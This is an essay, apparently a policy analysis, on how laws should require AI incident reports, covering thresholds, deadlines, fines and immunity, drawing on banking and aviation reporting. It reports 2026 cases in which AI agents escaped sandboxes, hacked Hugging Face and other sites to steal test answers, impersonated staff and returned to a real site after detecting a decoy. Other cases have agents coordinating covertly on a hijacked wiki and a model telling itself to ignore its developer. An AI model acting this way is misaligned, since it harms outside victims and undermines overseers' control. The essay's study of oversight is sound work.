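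In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block them and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, exploited an unknown software flaw to get online, then broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

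GovAI notes that Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold. The breach injured nobody, so only the deception trigger could have applied, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that each of its conditions was met. The models may have deceived OpenAI or simply used every available means to finish the task. The test was meant to provoke hacking, though presumably not of a real company. The third condition, a materially higher catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet when the damage was small.

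Requiring all the conditions at once weakens the incentive to report. Suppose a company knows exactly what its model did, expects a report to cost it 2, and expects hiding a reportable incident to cost it 5. It will report. But if its lawyers give each of three conditions a 60% chance, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold is only about 22%. The expected cost of silence falls to 1.1 and the company keeps quiet. With a single condition at 60%, that cost would be 3 and the company would still report. (These figures are invented.)

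The conditions also depend on facts a company may not know yet. Nobody can tell whether an agent was being deceptive, or whether its behaviour points to a larger danger, without an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so the law shouldn't require it beforehand.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, but said that an unreleased model was chiefly responsible. Fischer and Presta add that the breach did not clearly cause any of the harms on the Act's list. The Commission's non-binding guidance includes cybersecurity breaches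 among serious incidents. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered the documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes what followed as an investigation of both companies, whose models had entered three outside organisations. The AI Office sent them questions about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny.

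Asking for more was reasonable, but other companies may learn that a voluntary report leads to an investigation. Arnold and Llerena warn that, where reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information face closer scrutiny than those that don't. A clear duty to report would remove part of this disadvantage, because a company's rivals would have to report too.

OpenAI's handling of lesser events suggests that it interprets its duty to report narrowly. In May its agents used RubyGems, an online software registry, and outside researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this, and it filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). OpenAI agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each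 other. The Next Web writes that the Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki, but Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not file one.

The wiki case shows the difficulty of defining reportable events by harm. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable damage. OpenAI treated the episode as a research finding, not a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Most people would want to know that a company's agents had found a place to talk where nobody was watching, but none of the deadlines in the EU code clearly covers this case.

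### Should a near miss count?

In a GovAI policy brief, Zaheed Kara argues that the reporting laws do not reliably bring incidents to light. The public learned about recent ones from independent researchers, government testers, companies that AI agents had breached, and the developers' own announcements. A future event could reveal a serious weakness in a developer's controls without the developer being required to report it. If the developer also doesn't share what it learned, another company may learn the same lesson only through an accident.

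Near misses are useful because the same weakness often causes both harmless and harmful events. Luck may determine whether an agent that escapes its sandbox reaches a hobbyist's website or a hospital's server, but the fault in the sandbox is the same. Hoefer adds that repeated near misses can show which safeguards keep almost failing. If a law requires reports only after mass casualties, the government will mostly receive information it could have got from the news.

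The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, disagrees. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that broad definitions bring in so many reports that the serious ones become hard to find, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, making their reports hard to compare. The Forum would limit mandatory reports to events above a concrete threshold and leave near misses to voluntary channels. It runs one such channel, under an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities.

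Its members have an interest in a high threshold because they would have to file the extra reports, but the objection has some merit. An earlier example counted triaging a report as a loss of 1 and the harm that a true report could prevent as a loss of 50. Suppose that only one near miss in 300 gives anyone the chance to prevent such a harm. A near-miss report is then worth about 0.17 on average, much less than the 1 lost to triage, so the regulator would do better not to receive it.

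The answer changes if the near miss could have been a disaster, or if triage takes less effort. If the possible harm is 5,000 instead of 50, each report is worth about 17 at the same odds, which easily justifies the effort. To reduce the effort, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting developers combine and anonymise their reports, and file non-urgent ones on a regular schedule. If a quarterly list reduces the effort of triage to 0.1 per event, even minor near misses are worth reporting.

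Broad reporting rules cause serious reports to be missed only if the receiver can't tell them from the rest on arrival. A regulator with time to read 400 reports a year might receive ten about harm and 1,500 about near misses. If it picks reports at random, it will read about a quarter of them and miss seven or eight of the ten about harm. If it can pick out the reports of harm first, it will read all ten and still have time for 390 near misses.

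Sorting depends on what the reporter writes, and a company will be tempted to call a serious event minor. So the form should ask for facts that someone could check later, such as whether the agent reached a computer outside the company, how long it stayed there and whether it used someone else's password.

Requiring companies to report near misses reduces missed reports but increases false alarms, because whether an event could have caused harm is a matter of opinion, and companies will report some events that couldn't have. Truthful reports of trivial near misses aren't false alarms, but they also take up triage time. Requiring reports only when harm occurs leads to fewer false alarms but more missed reports, and it leaves the company to decide whether its AI caused the harm.

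The effect of requiring near-miss reports depends on how the rule defines a near miss. Hunton notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 lists misclassifications, drops in accuracy and downtime among the malfunctions that can lead to a serious incident. A near-miss rule that covered all of these, without requiring serious harm, would produce more reports than any regulator could handle. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control near miss more narrowly, as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. That definition would include a failed sandbox but not a slow chatbot, though a company would still have to judge what was foreseeable.

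The remaining disagreement is over whether reporting should be mandatory. Wei and Heim, whose nine industry studies include both mandatory and voluntary schemes, discuss combining mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels, which would let a regulator require reports of grave events and invite reports of the rest. The Forum says its members will share less if anything they tell each other can trigger a legal duty to report.

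But a voluntary channel works worst for the near misses that embarrass a company most. A reasonable compromise is to require prompt reports of near misses that could have killed people or that involved an agent escaping its developer's control, and periodic summaries of the others. The law would then cover more near misses than the Forum wants, but would avoid most of the excess reports it fears.

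### Should the rules cover training, testing and internal use?

Developers test and use their most capable models internally before releasing them. Arnold and Llerena expect the gap between internal and public models to grow, and note that developers often run internal models with fewer safeguards, especially when testing the worst a model can do. A law that covers only released models therefore misses the period when a developer knows least about its model. GovAI recommends also covering incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

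Most of the cases that prompted governments to act in 2026 happened inside developers or testing firms. Besides the Hugging Face case, they include the Medicare case, in which OpenAI's models entered a restricted portal for Australian health statistics during internal training and evaluation, and break-ins by Google's Gemini at three companies. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular had apparently set up a test incorrectly in May, and the models got onto the open web and into the companies' servers, reportedly without taking any information.

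Requiring reports of incidents during tests reduces missed reports but may produce many false alarms, because testers often try to make a model misbehave. If a model breaks into a dummy server that researchers built for it to attack, the test has worked. The US state laws exclude behaviour that a test was designed to provoke, but people can disagree about what that includes. OpenAI asked its models to hack things, for example, so it is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face was part of what the test was designed to provoke.

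A simpler rule would be to report any test in which a model affects a person or system outside the test environment. This would have covered Hugging Face, Medicare, the Gemini break-ins and Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police. It would exclude the dummy server, and nobody would have to work out what the model intended.

However, the rule would miss some internal events that matter. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that models in separate training runs used an internal software store as a message board for requests and answers. It also reports that an unreleased model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore messages from its developer, and that OpenAI found 27 such notes. Both events stayed within the company. The quarterly list would suit events like these, because they rarely need an urgent response but may be early signs of something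 worse.

Reporting duties can also discourage testing. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a law that requires a report only when a risk assessment finds a problem, but sets no standard for how thorough the assessment must be. The easiest way to comply is to assess less. More problems would then go unreported, and the regulator would see a reassuring drop in reported incidents. A law that covers testing should therefore also require a minimum amount of testing.

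Lawmakers also have to decide which companies a reporting law covers. The RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that these are weak indicators of an agent's risk, which depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it is deployed. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a small firm's agent did the same thing by accident, a law with a compute threshold might not require the firm to report it. Covering such firms would reduce missed reports, but many of them have never investigated an AI incident, so they would probably send more false alarms than large developers do.

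### When should the clock start?

The Medicare case shows how much a reporting delay depends on whether it is counted from the event or from its discovery. OpenAI's models entered the Medicare portal on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), though OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached individual patients' records. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) says the company discovered the breach in August. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

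According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before giving notice, so it found out around 10 August. A 72-hour deadline from discovery would have required notice by about 13 August, four weeks earlier. It wouldn't have shortened the other eight weeks of the delay, because OpenAI was unaware of the breach for nearly all of them. The new deadlines in New York and Illinois probably wouldn't have applied, since the breach injured nobody.

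If the reporting deadline runs from the moment of discovery, companies report earlier and quietly drop fewer incidents while investigating. They also raise more false alarms, because some discoveries turn out to be nothing. But this rule rewards companies for not looking, since a developer that never reads its logs may discover nothing it has to report, while a more careful one that finds an incident every month has 12 deadlines a year that it could miss.

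If the reporting deadline runs from when a company confirms an incident, there will be fewer false alarms, because the company checks the facts before it reports. But the company can then put off the deadline by leaving an investigation open for months, or never finishing it, without breaking any rule. Reports can be late even when the company acts in good faith. Fischer and Presta note that OpenAI apologised to Australia for waiting to complete its internal investigation when it should have shared preliminary findings.

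Article 73 combines both kinds of deadline. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and in any case within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The provider has some time to check but can't delay indefinitely, which seems better than either deadline alone. It doesn't help when a company fails to notice an incident.

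One way to deal with that company is to count the reporting deadline from when it should have discovered the incident. But regulators and companies would then argue about what a reasonable developer would have noticed, and cautious companies would report every odd log entry to be safe. Requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs is more direct. GovAI wants the law to specify what data they must preserve. The AI Act already requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that this period may end before anyone recognises an attack that built up gradually. One of the incidents OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from the previous October.

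A rule should also specify whose knowledge starts the reporting period. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki takeover for weeks before the company confirmed it on 5 September. If a company "becomes aware" only when its lawyers accept that something happened, the lawyers control when the period starts. The period would start earlier if it ran from when any employee writes down a suspicion, but managers may then discourage people from writing things down. Counting from the first written report to a manager or safety team is probably a workable compromise, provided that employees can make such reports without asking permission.

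OpenAI's own rules have this last feature. In OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September 2026, the company set out how it will disclose unexpected behaviour by its models. Fried and Sabin explain that any employee may flag a case and that staff who want to disclose one but get overruled can appeal to senior leaders. The safety and alignment teams then assign the case to one of three tracks:

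- OpenAI publishes a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days.
- It publishes a case that needs a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- A case that needs a larger investigation takes longer. This track will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties.

The deadlines are short for ordinary cases and cover events that no law mentions. But a breach like the ones at Hugging Face or Services Australia would probably go on the slow track, so the outsiders with the most at stake would be the least certain of when a report would appear. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, although legal and security obligations can delay the details. Another problem is that these are deadlines for publication, and victims need to know much sooner than the public does.

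The Gemini case shows why there should be separate deadlines for telling the victim and telling the public. Google confirmed the May break-ins in mid-September, and according to Fischer and Presta it did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. They say Google was silent for nearly two months, presumably counting from when it learned of the break-ins. Waiting to tell the public can be justified if it gives a victim time to repair a weakness before other attackers hear of it, but that reason doesn't justify waiting to tell the victim, who can't repair anything until someone explains what happened.

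### A short notice first, a full report later

Early deadlines also have drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that some only work if the company has already found the cause and measured the damage. If it hasn't, it must either guess or rush the analysis, and the regulator gets an unreliable report. Reporting may also take up the time of people who could be stopping the incident.

Arnold and Llerena propose requiring a simple notice where speed matters and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the event. The threshold formula shows why this helps. Suppose silence about a real incident has an expected cost of 5 and a correct report earns nothing. If the law requires a full report within three days, and that report costs 3 to write and another 2 if it proves to be a false alarm, the company will report only if it is at least 71% sure that the incident is real. If the law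 instead requires a one-page notice that costs 0.2 and can be withdrawn without consequences, the threshold falls to 4%.

The notice therefore reduces missed and late reports but produces more false alarms. Most of these should do little harm, because the company can withdraw them as soon as it knows better. The regulator should not count withdrawn notices against a company or publish them as incidents. Otherwise being wrong would again hurt the company, and it would raise its threshold for reporting. The regulator should, however, visit a company that withdraws every notice it sends.

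The second stage needs its own deadline, or the regulator may never get more than the notice. Signatories of the EU code must update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it. US state laws require little more than a date and a brief summary. Such a report on the Hugging Face breach would have left out how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen similar behaviour before. Arnold and Llerena want regulators to have the power to ask such questions, since nobody can list them all in advance.

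A prompt notice does little good if it reaches the wrong person. OpenAI sent its Medicare notice to a general email address at Services Australia, and emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that the delays continued inside the government. A reporting scheme should name one contact who is always on duty and specify who must be told next. Some US state laws make it harder to pass information on because they restrict what an agency can share from developers' assessments of their internal models, even though the federal government may be better able to judge the danger.

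## Setting penalties for silence without causing needless reports

A deadline changes little if missing it costs a company less than meeting it. Economists made this comparison for polluters and other offenders long before anyone applied it to AI. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied what an authority gains by letting offenders report themselves. Suppose a factory that hides a chemical spill has a 10% chance of getting caught and would then pay $1 million. The authority can instead charge slightly under $100,000 if the factory confesses. The factory expects to pay about the same either way, so it has as much reason as before to prevent spills. But the authority no longer has to look for the spills that factories confess, and a factory that confesses pays a known amount instead of risking the $1 million penalty.

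In 1999, Robert Innes extended the argument to damage that the offender can still repair. A factory that reports a spill can clean it up at once, which it usually won't do if it is hiding the spill. Early repair may be the larger benefit for AI incidents, because victims often learn of an attack only from the developer.

An AI company facing the same $1 million fine and 10% chance of discovery will report an incident only if reporting would cost it less than $100,000 in total, including lost business and lawsuits, and a single lawsuit could cost more than that.

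### How large are the fines?

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Member states set the penalties for failing to report incidents with high-risk systems.

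When a hidden incident is discovered, the company faces lawsuits and lost customers as well as a fine. The lawsuits and lost customers probably cost it more than they would have after a prompt report. A hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue would lose $2 million by reporting an incident, and $3 million plus the fine if it hid the incident and was discovered. If d is the chance of discovery, the company reports when 2 < d × (3 + fine), with amounts in millions of dollars. The figures in the table apply when the law clearly covers the incident and the authority imposes the maximum fine.

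| Maximum fine | Company reports if the chance of discovery is above |
|---|---|
| No fine | 67% |
| $1 million (SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act) | 50% |
| $3 million (a later violation of the RAISE Act) | 33% |
| $600 million (EU AI Act, at 3% of turnover) | 0.33% |

The American fines make only a modest difference, because the lawsuits matter more. SB 53 also penalises a developer for breaking its own published safety framework, so an honest report could lead to a fine. The EU's maximum fine is much larger, but companies don't plan around maximums. If this company expected a fine of $6 million, or 1% of the EU maximum, it would keep quiet unless the chance of discovery was above 22%.

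### How likely is discovery?

Doubling the chance of discovery raises the expected cost of hiding an incident more than doubling the fine does. At a 10% chance and a $1 million fine, the company above expects hiding to cost $400,000. Doubling the fine raises that to $500,000, while doubling the chance of discovery raises it to $800,000, because it doubles the expected cost of lawsuits as well as the expected fine.

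The chance of discovery also grows with time. If somebody has a 10% chance of coming across the evidence each year, the chance over five years is about 41%. An executive who expects to leave next year may care only about the 10% chance in the first year.

In 2026 outsiders found several incidents by searching public records. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, examined public scans from a web security service and found that AI agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access and had tried to hack three public data providers: the University of New Mexico, Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The researchers linked at least some of this activity to OpenAI and traced it back to at least 6 March, two months before the earliest incident then known. Nolan (2026), in *Report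 reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, adds that the agents may have attacked a cryptocurrency exchange as recently as September.

Outside researchers also spotted the takeover of the German wiki, in August, and shared their findings with Reuters. When Reuters published the story on 4 September, OpenAI said it could not respond meaningfully to a report it had not had a chance to review, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI agents took over a website* (2026).

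These agents left traces on websites that anyone could read. An OpenAI model also wrote notes telling itself to ignore its developer, but those were in the company's own files, where no outsider could have come across them. A fine large enough to make companies report the first kind of incident may therefore be far too small to make them report the second. One discovery can lead to others, though. Matias and Zhang note that after the Hugging Face breach, developers quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed.

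Victims can also raise the chance of discovery. After the breach, Hugging Face improved its monitoring so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But a victim that notices an attack may not know who is behind it, and Hugging Face did not. A legal duty to tell victims helps because they can then publish their own accounts.

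### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October 2026 incident in which Trajectory Labs, a firm that tests AI models, gave a group of agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI, for benchmark answers that did not exist. They probed for hidden parts of the site, tried to insert commands into its database and impersonated Epoch employees by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and returned to it twice. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports no access to private data.

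According to Neely, no law required Trajectory or Epoch to publish anything, but both published accounts on the same day. Trajectory described its own failures, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Epoch proposed that testing firms should, at minimum, get consent before a test, monitor it while it runs and report fully afterwards.

Neely attributes this openness to each side's certainty that the other would publish. That is plausible for Trajectory, because its victim's main work is publishing research, and the company in the table reports even without a fine once the chance of discovery passes 67%. It is less plausible for Epoch, which, as the victim, had much less to hide.

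However, a single case can't show that the prospect of exposure prompted the disclosure. The two published on the same day, which suggests they had coordinated, and Neely acknowledges that both had reputational reasons to be open. Trajectory sells safety testing, so candour may have been good for business whatever Epoch did. In its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed its agents' unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, but a government institute has its own reasons for disclosure.

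The mechanism also depends on the victim noticing the attack. Most victims in the Irregular case did not, and a testing firm has much less reason to expect exposure when victims are unaware of the attack.

### When banks cry wolf

So far we have assumed that the company knows it had an incident. Often it has only an odd log entry and a suspicion, and a large penalty can then lead it to file too many reports. Suppose filing a report costs the company from the table $100,000, plus another $2 million if the incident turns out to be real, and hiding a real incident carries a 10% chance of discovery. Under California's maximum fine, the company stays silent even when it is certain the incident is real, while under the EU maximum it reports anything with more than about a 1-in-580 chance of being real.

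Banks have faced pressure to report needlessly for decades. US banks must report any transaction they find suspicious, and the rules leave "suspicious" vague so that criminals can't learn how to avoid being reported. Banks pay fines for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers, one of whom was Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate.

*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models this result. A bank can pay to check a transaction, and the check gives an alarming or reassuring sign, which may be wrong. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction. The government sees whether the bank reported, but not how suspicious the bank was, and chooses how hard to investigate reported and unreported transactions. It fines the bank if it proves laundering in a transaction the bank did not report.

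Suppose one transaction in ten is money laundering and the sign is right 90% of the time. (Real laundering is presumably much rarer.) A transaction with an alarming sign then has a 50% chance of being laundering, and one with a reassuring sign has a 1.2% chance. Checking a transaction costs the bank 1, filing a report costs another 1, and the government catches 10% of the laundering that banks don't report. The size of the fine then determines what the bank does:

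- Below about 131, the bank saves money by not checking at all.
- Between 131 and 820, it checks every transaction and reports the alarming ones.
- Above 820, it reports everything, because even a 1.2% chance of laundering and a 10% chance of getting caught make silence cost more than a report.

If the bank reports every transaction, investigators learn no more than if it had reported none. As the fine rises in Takáts's model, successful prosecutions therefore increase at first, then fall back to their original level.

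Better enforcement can also cause needless reports. If the government starts catching 20% of unreported laundering instead of 10%, both limits on the fine halve, to about 66 and 410. A fine of 600, which used to work well, would now make the bank report everything. Takáts concludes that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more, which already puts more pressure on the bank. For the same reason, an AI regulator that gets much better at finding hidden incidents should consider lowering its fines.

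### Did this happen in practice?

US figures fit the theory. Takáts cites data showing that money laundering fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Annual filings by banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet estimates of the amount of laundering hardly changed, and prosecutions declined after peaking in 1999. In 2005 FinCEN, the US agency that receives the reports, worried that banks were reporting defensively, filing to avoid trouble whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

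The figures cover only a few years in one country, and Takáts calls the evidence scattered. Federal investigators also changed their priorities after the September 2001 attacks, which could have reduced prosecutions regardless of how banks reported. And a report that doesn't lead to a laundering case may still help solve another crime.

Italian data show that pressure can also improve reporting. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) measured how banks' reports changed after on-site inspections, relative to those of other banks. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, because the Italian banks may not have reached the upper limit beyond which pressure produces needless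 reports. Below that limit, a bank that has neglected its checks will file more and better reports when pressure first rises.

In the United States, FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, up from fewer than 700,000 in 2004, though more types of business now have to file. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry lobby group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement about only 4% of its reports. The reports are probably more useful than that figure suggests, because the banks would like to file less and the figure leaves out investigators who search the database without contacting anyone.

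### What to do about too many reports

Suppose an AI regulator can examine 200 reports a year, in an industry that has 60 real incidents a year. With a low fine for failing to report, it receives 100 reports, examines them all, and finds the 30 that describe real incidents. With a high fine, it receives 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe real incidents. If it can't tell which reports are more likely to describe real incidents, it examines 200 at random and finds about ten of the 50.

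The high fine cuts missed reports from 30 to 10, but 40 real incidents are now in reports that nobody has examined. The regulator should therefore judge its fines by how many real incidents it finds rather than by the reporting rate alone.

| Remedy | Needless reports | Missed reports | Real reports nobody examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower fines | Fewer | More | Fewer |
| A fee per report | Fewer | More, especially from small firms | Fewer |
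| Penalties for careless reports | Fewer | More, if companies fear punishment for honest mistakes | Fewer |
| Graded categories | About as many, but easier to set aside | Little change | Far fewer, if the grades are honest |
| More triage staff | Little change at first | Little change at first | Fewer |

The regulator could lower the fine without going back to 100 reports. If a middling fine brought in 200 reports, 38 of them real, the regulator could examine them all and find 38 incidents. Another 22 incidents would go unreported, more than at the high fine, but the regulator would find almost four times as many as it did then. If it lowered the fine too far, companies might stop looking for incidents, like the bank that saves money by not checking. Takáts also suggests a period without fines for banks that report well, which is a limited form of immunity.

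Charging a fee for each report discourages companies from reporting cases they barely suspect. In the bank example, a fee that raised the cost of a report from 1 to 2 would widen the range of workable fines from 131–820 to about 151–1,640. Takáts suggests returning the money to the industry as a whole, so that the fee changes what banks do without making them poorer on average. A flat fee has a drawback for AI, because a company that searches its logs carefully and finds ten incidents would pay ten times as much as one that finds a single incident. Refunding the fee for every confirmed incident would solve most of this problem, though companies would still hesitate to report doubtful ones.

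Penalties for careless reports seem fairer, but the regulator has to distinguish carelessness from bad luck. In Takáts's model, nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew. But AI companies often keep logs, so a regulator could check whether anyone had looked at the relevant log before the company filed its report. The regulator should exempt the short first notices described earlier from these penalties.

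Hiring more staff works but is expensive. The regulator would have to examine about 600 of the 1,000 reports to find 30 incidents, the number it finds at the low fine, and all 1,000 to find all 50. In the units used earlier, triaging a report costs 1 and a true report prevents harm worth 50. If the regulator examined every report, going from 100 reports to 1,000 would add 900 in triage costs and find 20 more incidents worth 1,000, so the high fine would yield a net gain of only 100. If the extra staff also uncovered unreported incidents, companies would be under more pressure to report and would send in still more reports, unless the regulator lowered the fine.

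Graded categories let a report show how suspicious the company was. Takáts's investigators struggle because banks' reports can't show this. Suppose companies mark each of the 1,000 reports as "probable" or "doubtful". The probable pile has 150 reports, 40 of them real, and the doubtful pile has 850, ten of them real. The regulator examines the whole probable pile and 50 of the doubtful reports, and finds about 41 incidents with no extra staff. Unreported incidents also stay as rare as the high fine made them.

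Companies may misuse the grades by marking embarrassing incidents as doubtful so that nobody looks at them, or by marking everything as probable to be safe. The regulator can check a random sample of doubtful reports and penalise a company whose own logs clearly contradict its grade. It should not penalise a company merely because a doubtful event turned out to be real, or companies will soon mark every report as probable.

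The incidents of 2026 suggest that regulators hear too little about AI incidents, so excessive reporting is not yet the main problem. American fines are also small compared with the cost of the lawsuits a report could bring. It makes sense to start by making unreported incidents more likely to be discovered, through duties to keep logs and tell victims, and to include graded categories in the first version of the reporting form. Fees aren't needed until reports are increasing faster than confirmed incidents.

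## Offering protection from punishment in exchange for a report

Besides fining people who stay silent, a regulator can promise not to punish people for what they report. The FAA made pilots that promise in 1968. It has since withdrawn the promise, renewed it, handed the reports to another agency and narrowed the terms. The results give some idea of which parts of the arrangement persuade people to report.

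### How NASA came to collect pilots' mistakes

From 1968 to 1971 the FAA ran a programme for reporting near-collisions between aircraft. It offered immunity at first but revoked it after about a year. According to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), so few reports then came in that the FAA abandoned the programme. Many of the people who had supplied the data also believed the FAA had manipulated it or left parts out.

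In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The following spring the FAA opened a broader reporting scheme that covered any kind of safety problem, and again offered to waive punishment. Most aviation organisations opposed it. A pilots' magazine explained that citizens were reluctant to work with "the cops who might punish them".

The FAA then asked NASA to take over as an "honest broker". NASA had no power over anyone's licence, and scientists at its Ames Research Center were already studying human error in aviation. The FAA also negotiated with associations of pilots, aircraft owners and air traffic controllers, which agreed to recommend the scheme to their members after the FAA removed airline names and aircraft makes from the database. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976, and the volume of reports rose about tenfold. Its designers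 had expected 2,000 reports a year and got more than 5,000.

### The path of a report

Eisenbraun describes what NASA did with each report in the 1970s:

1. A pilot, or a lawyer with aviation experience, checked it for signs of a crime or an accident. NASA forwarded crimes to the Justice Department and accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, with the reporter's name attached and a copy to the FAA. No other report left NASA with a name on it.
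2. NASA looked for urgent dangers and gave those reports priority. It did not look for violations of FAA rules.
3. An analyst read the report and telephoned the reporter if something was unclear. About 16% of reports needed a call, and analysts reached about 70% of those reporters.
4. The analyst cut off the identification strip, the part of the form with the reporter's contact details, and blacked out anything else that might identify someone. NASA aimed to finish this within 72 hours.
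5. NASA sent the strip back to the reporter as proof of filing, entered the rest into its database and destroyed the original after 45 days.

The report is therefore confidential for a few days, and after that not even NASA knows who wrote it. The procedure has changed little since, apart from electronic filing. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), advisory circular 00-46F, sets out the current terms and states that nobody has ever breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

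One early report came from a pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night. A controller had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet and then steered him by radar. Worried about the mountains, he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before someone told him it was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas. The pilot survived and broke no obvious rule, so without the two reports the FAA might have learned of the problem from a crash.

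### The dispute of 1979

Originally, if anyone reported an incident within five days, the FAA waived punishment for everyone involved. In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, announced that he would end this immunity. NASA would still keep names secret, but the FAA would punish any violation it learned about in some other way, whether or not the pilot had filed a report.

Figures from 1976 and 1977 supported Bond. The FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in those two years, and immunity prevented another 116. Enforcement actions against airlines and their staff fell by 22% over the same period, although air traffic grew. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they thought they had come close to a violation. Bond also said the FAA already knew about most of the problems in the reports.

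Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA missed its 45-day deadline for asking NASA whether anyone had reported an incident. In another 40% of the cases, Burton found faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. The system's defenders added that only about 3% of its 5,500 reports a year involved enforcement.

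These figures are consistent. The 116 blocked cases were 26% of the 440 that the FAA could otherwise have completed, and about 19% even excluding those that missed the deadline. That is a serious loss for an agency that enforces rules. But the database held thousands of reports, and few of them concerned a case that the FAA was pursuing.

The 3% figure is also a poor measure of how many people filed to protect themselves, because it comes from comparing NASA's reports with the FAA's inquiries. Pilots who file as a precaution do so before they know whether the FAA will inquire, and in most cases it never does. The share who filed out of fear could therefore have been much higher than 3%.

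Bond also argued that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. They had no violation of their own to hide, so he expected them to keep reporting. But the old rule had also protected the colleagues they reported on. The president of the controllers' union warned that controllers would be very reluctant to report candidly if doing so could get a fellow controller or a pilot into trouble.

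Distrust of the FAA made the dispute worse. NASA had recently published a report that contradicted the FAA's projections of near-collisions, and a consumer group's safety consultant suspected the FAA of wanting to weaken a source of embarrassing findings. Many pilots also didn't understand that Bond planned to keep names secret. The president of the largest pilots' union predicted that no pilot would provide details and then "have the FAA build a case against him", although the plan did not allow the FAA to do that.

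In the compromise that followed, the FAA kept immunity but limited it to the person who files. That person has ten days to do so and must be able to prove it. The FAA now finishes its investigation and may record a violation, but gives up the penalty. Under the current circular, it imposes neither a fine nor a licence suspension if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
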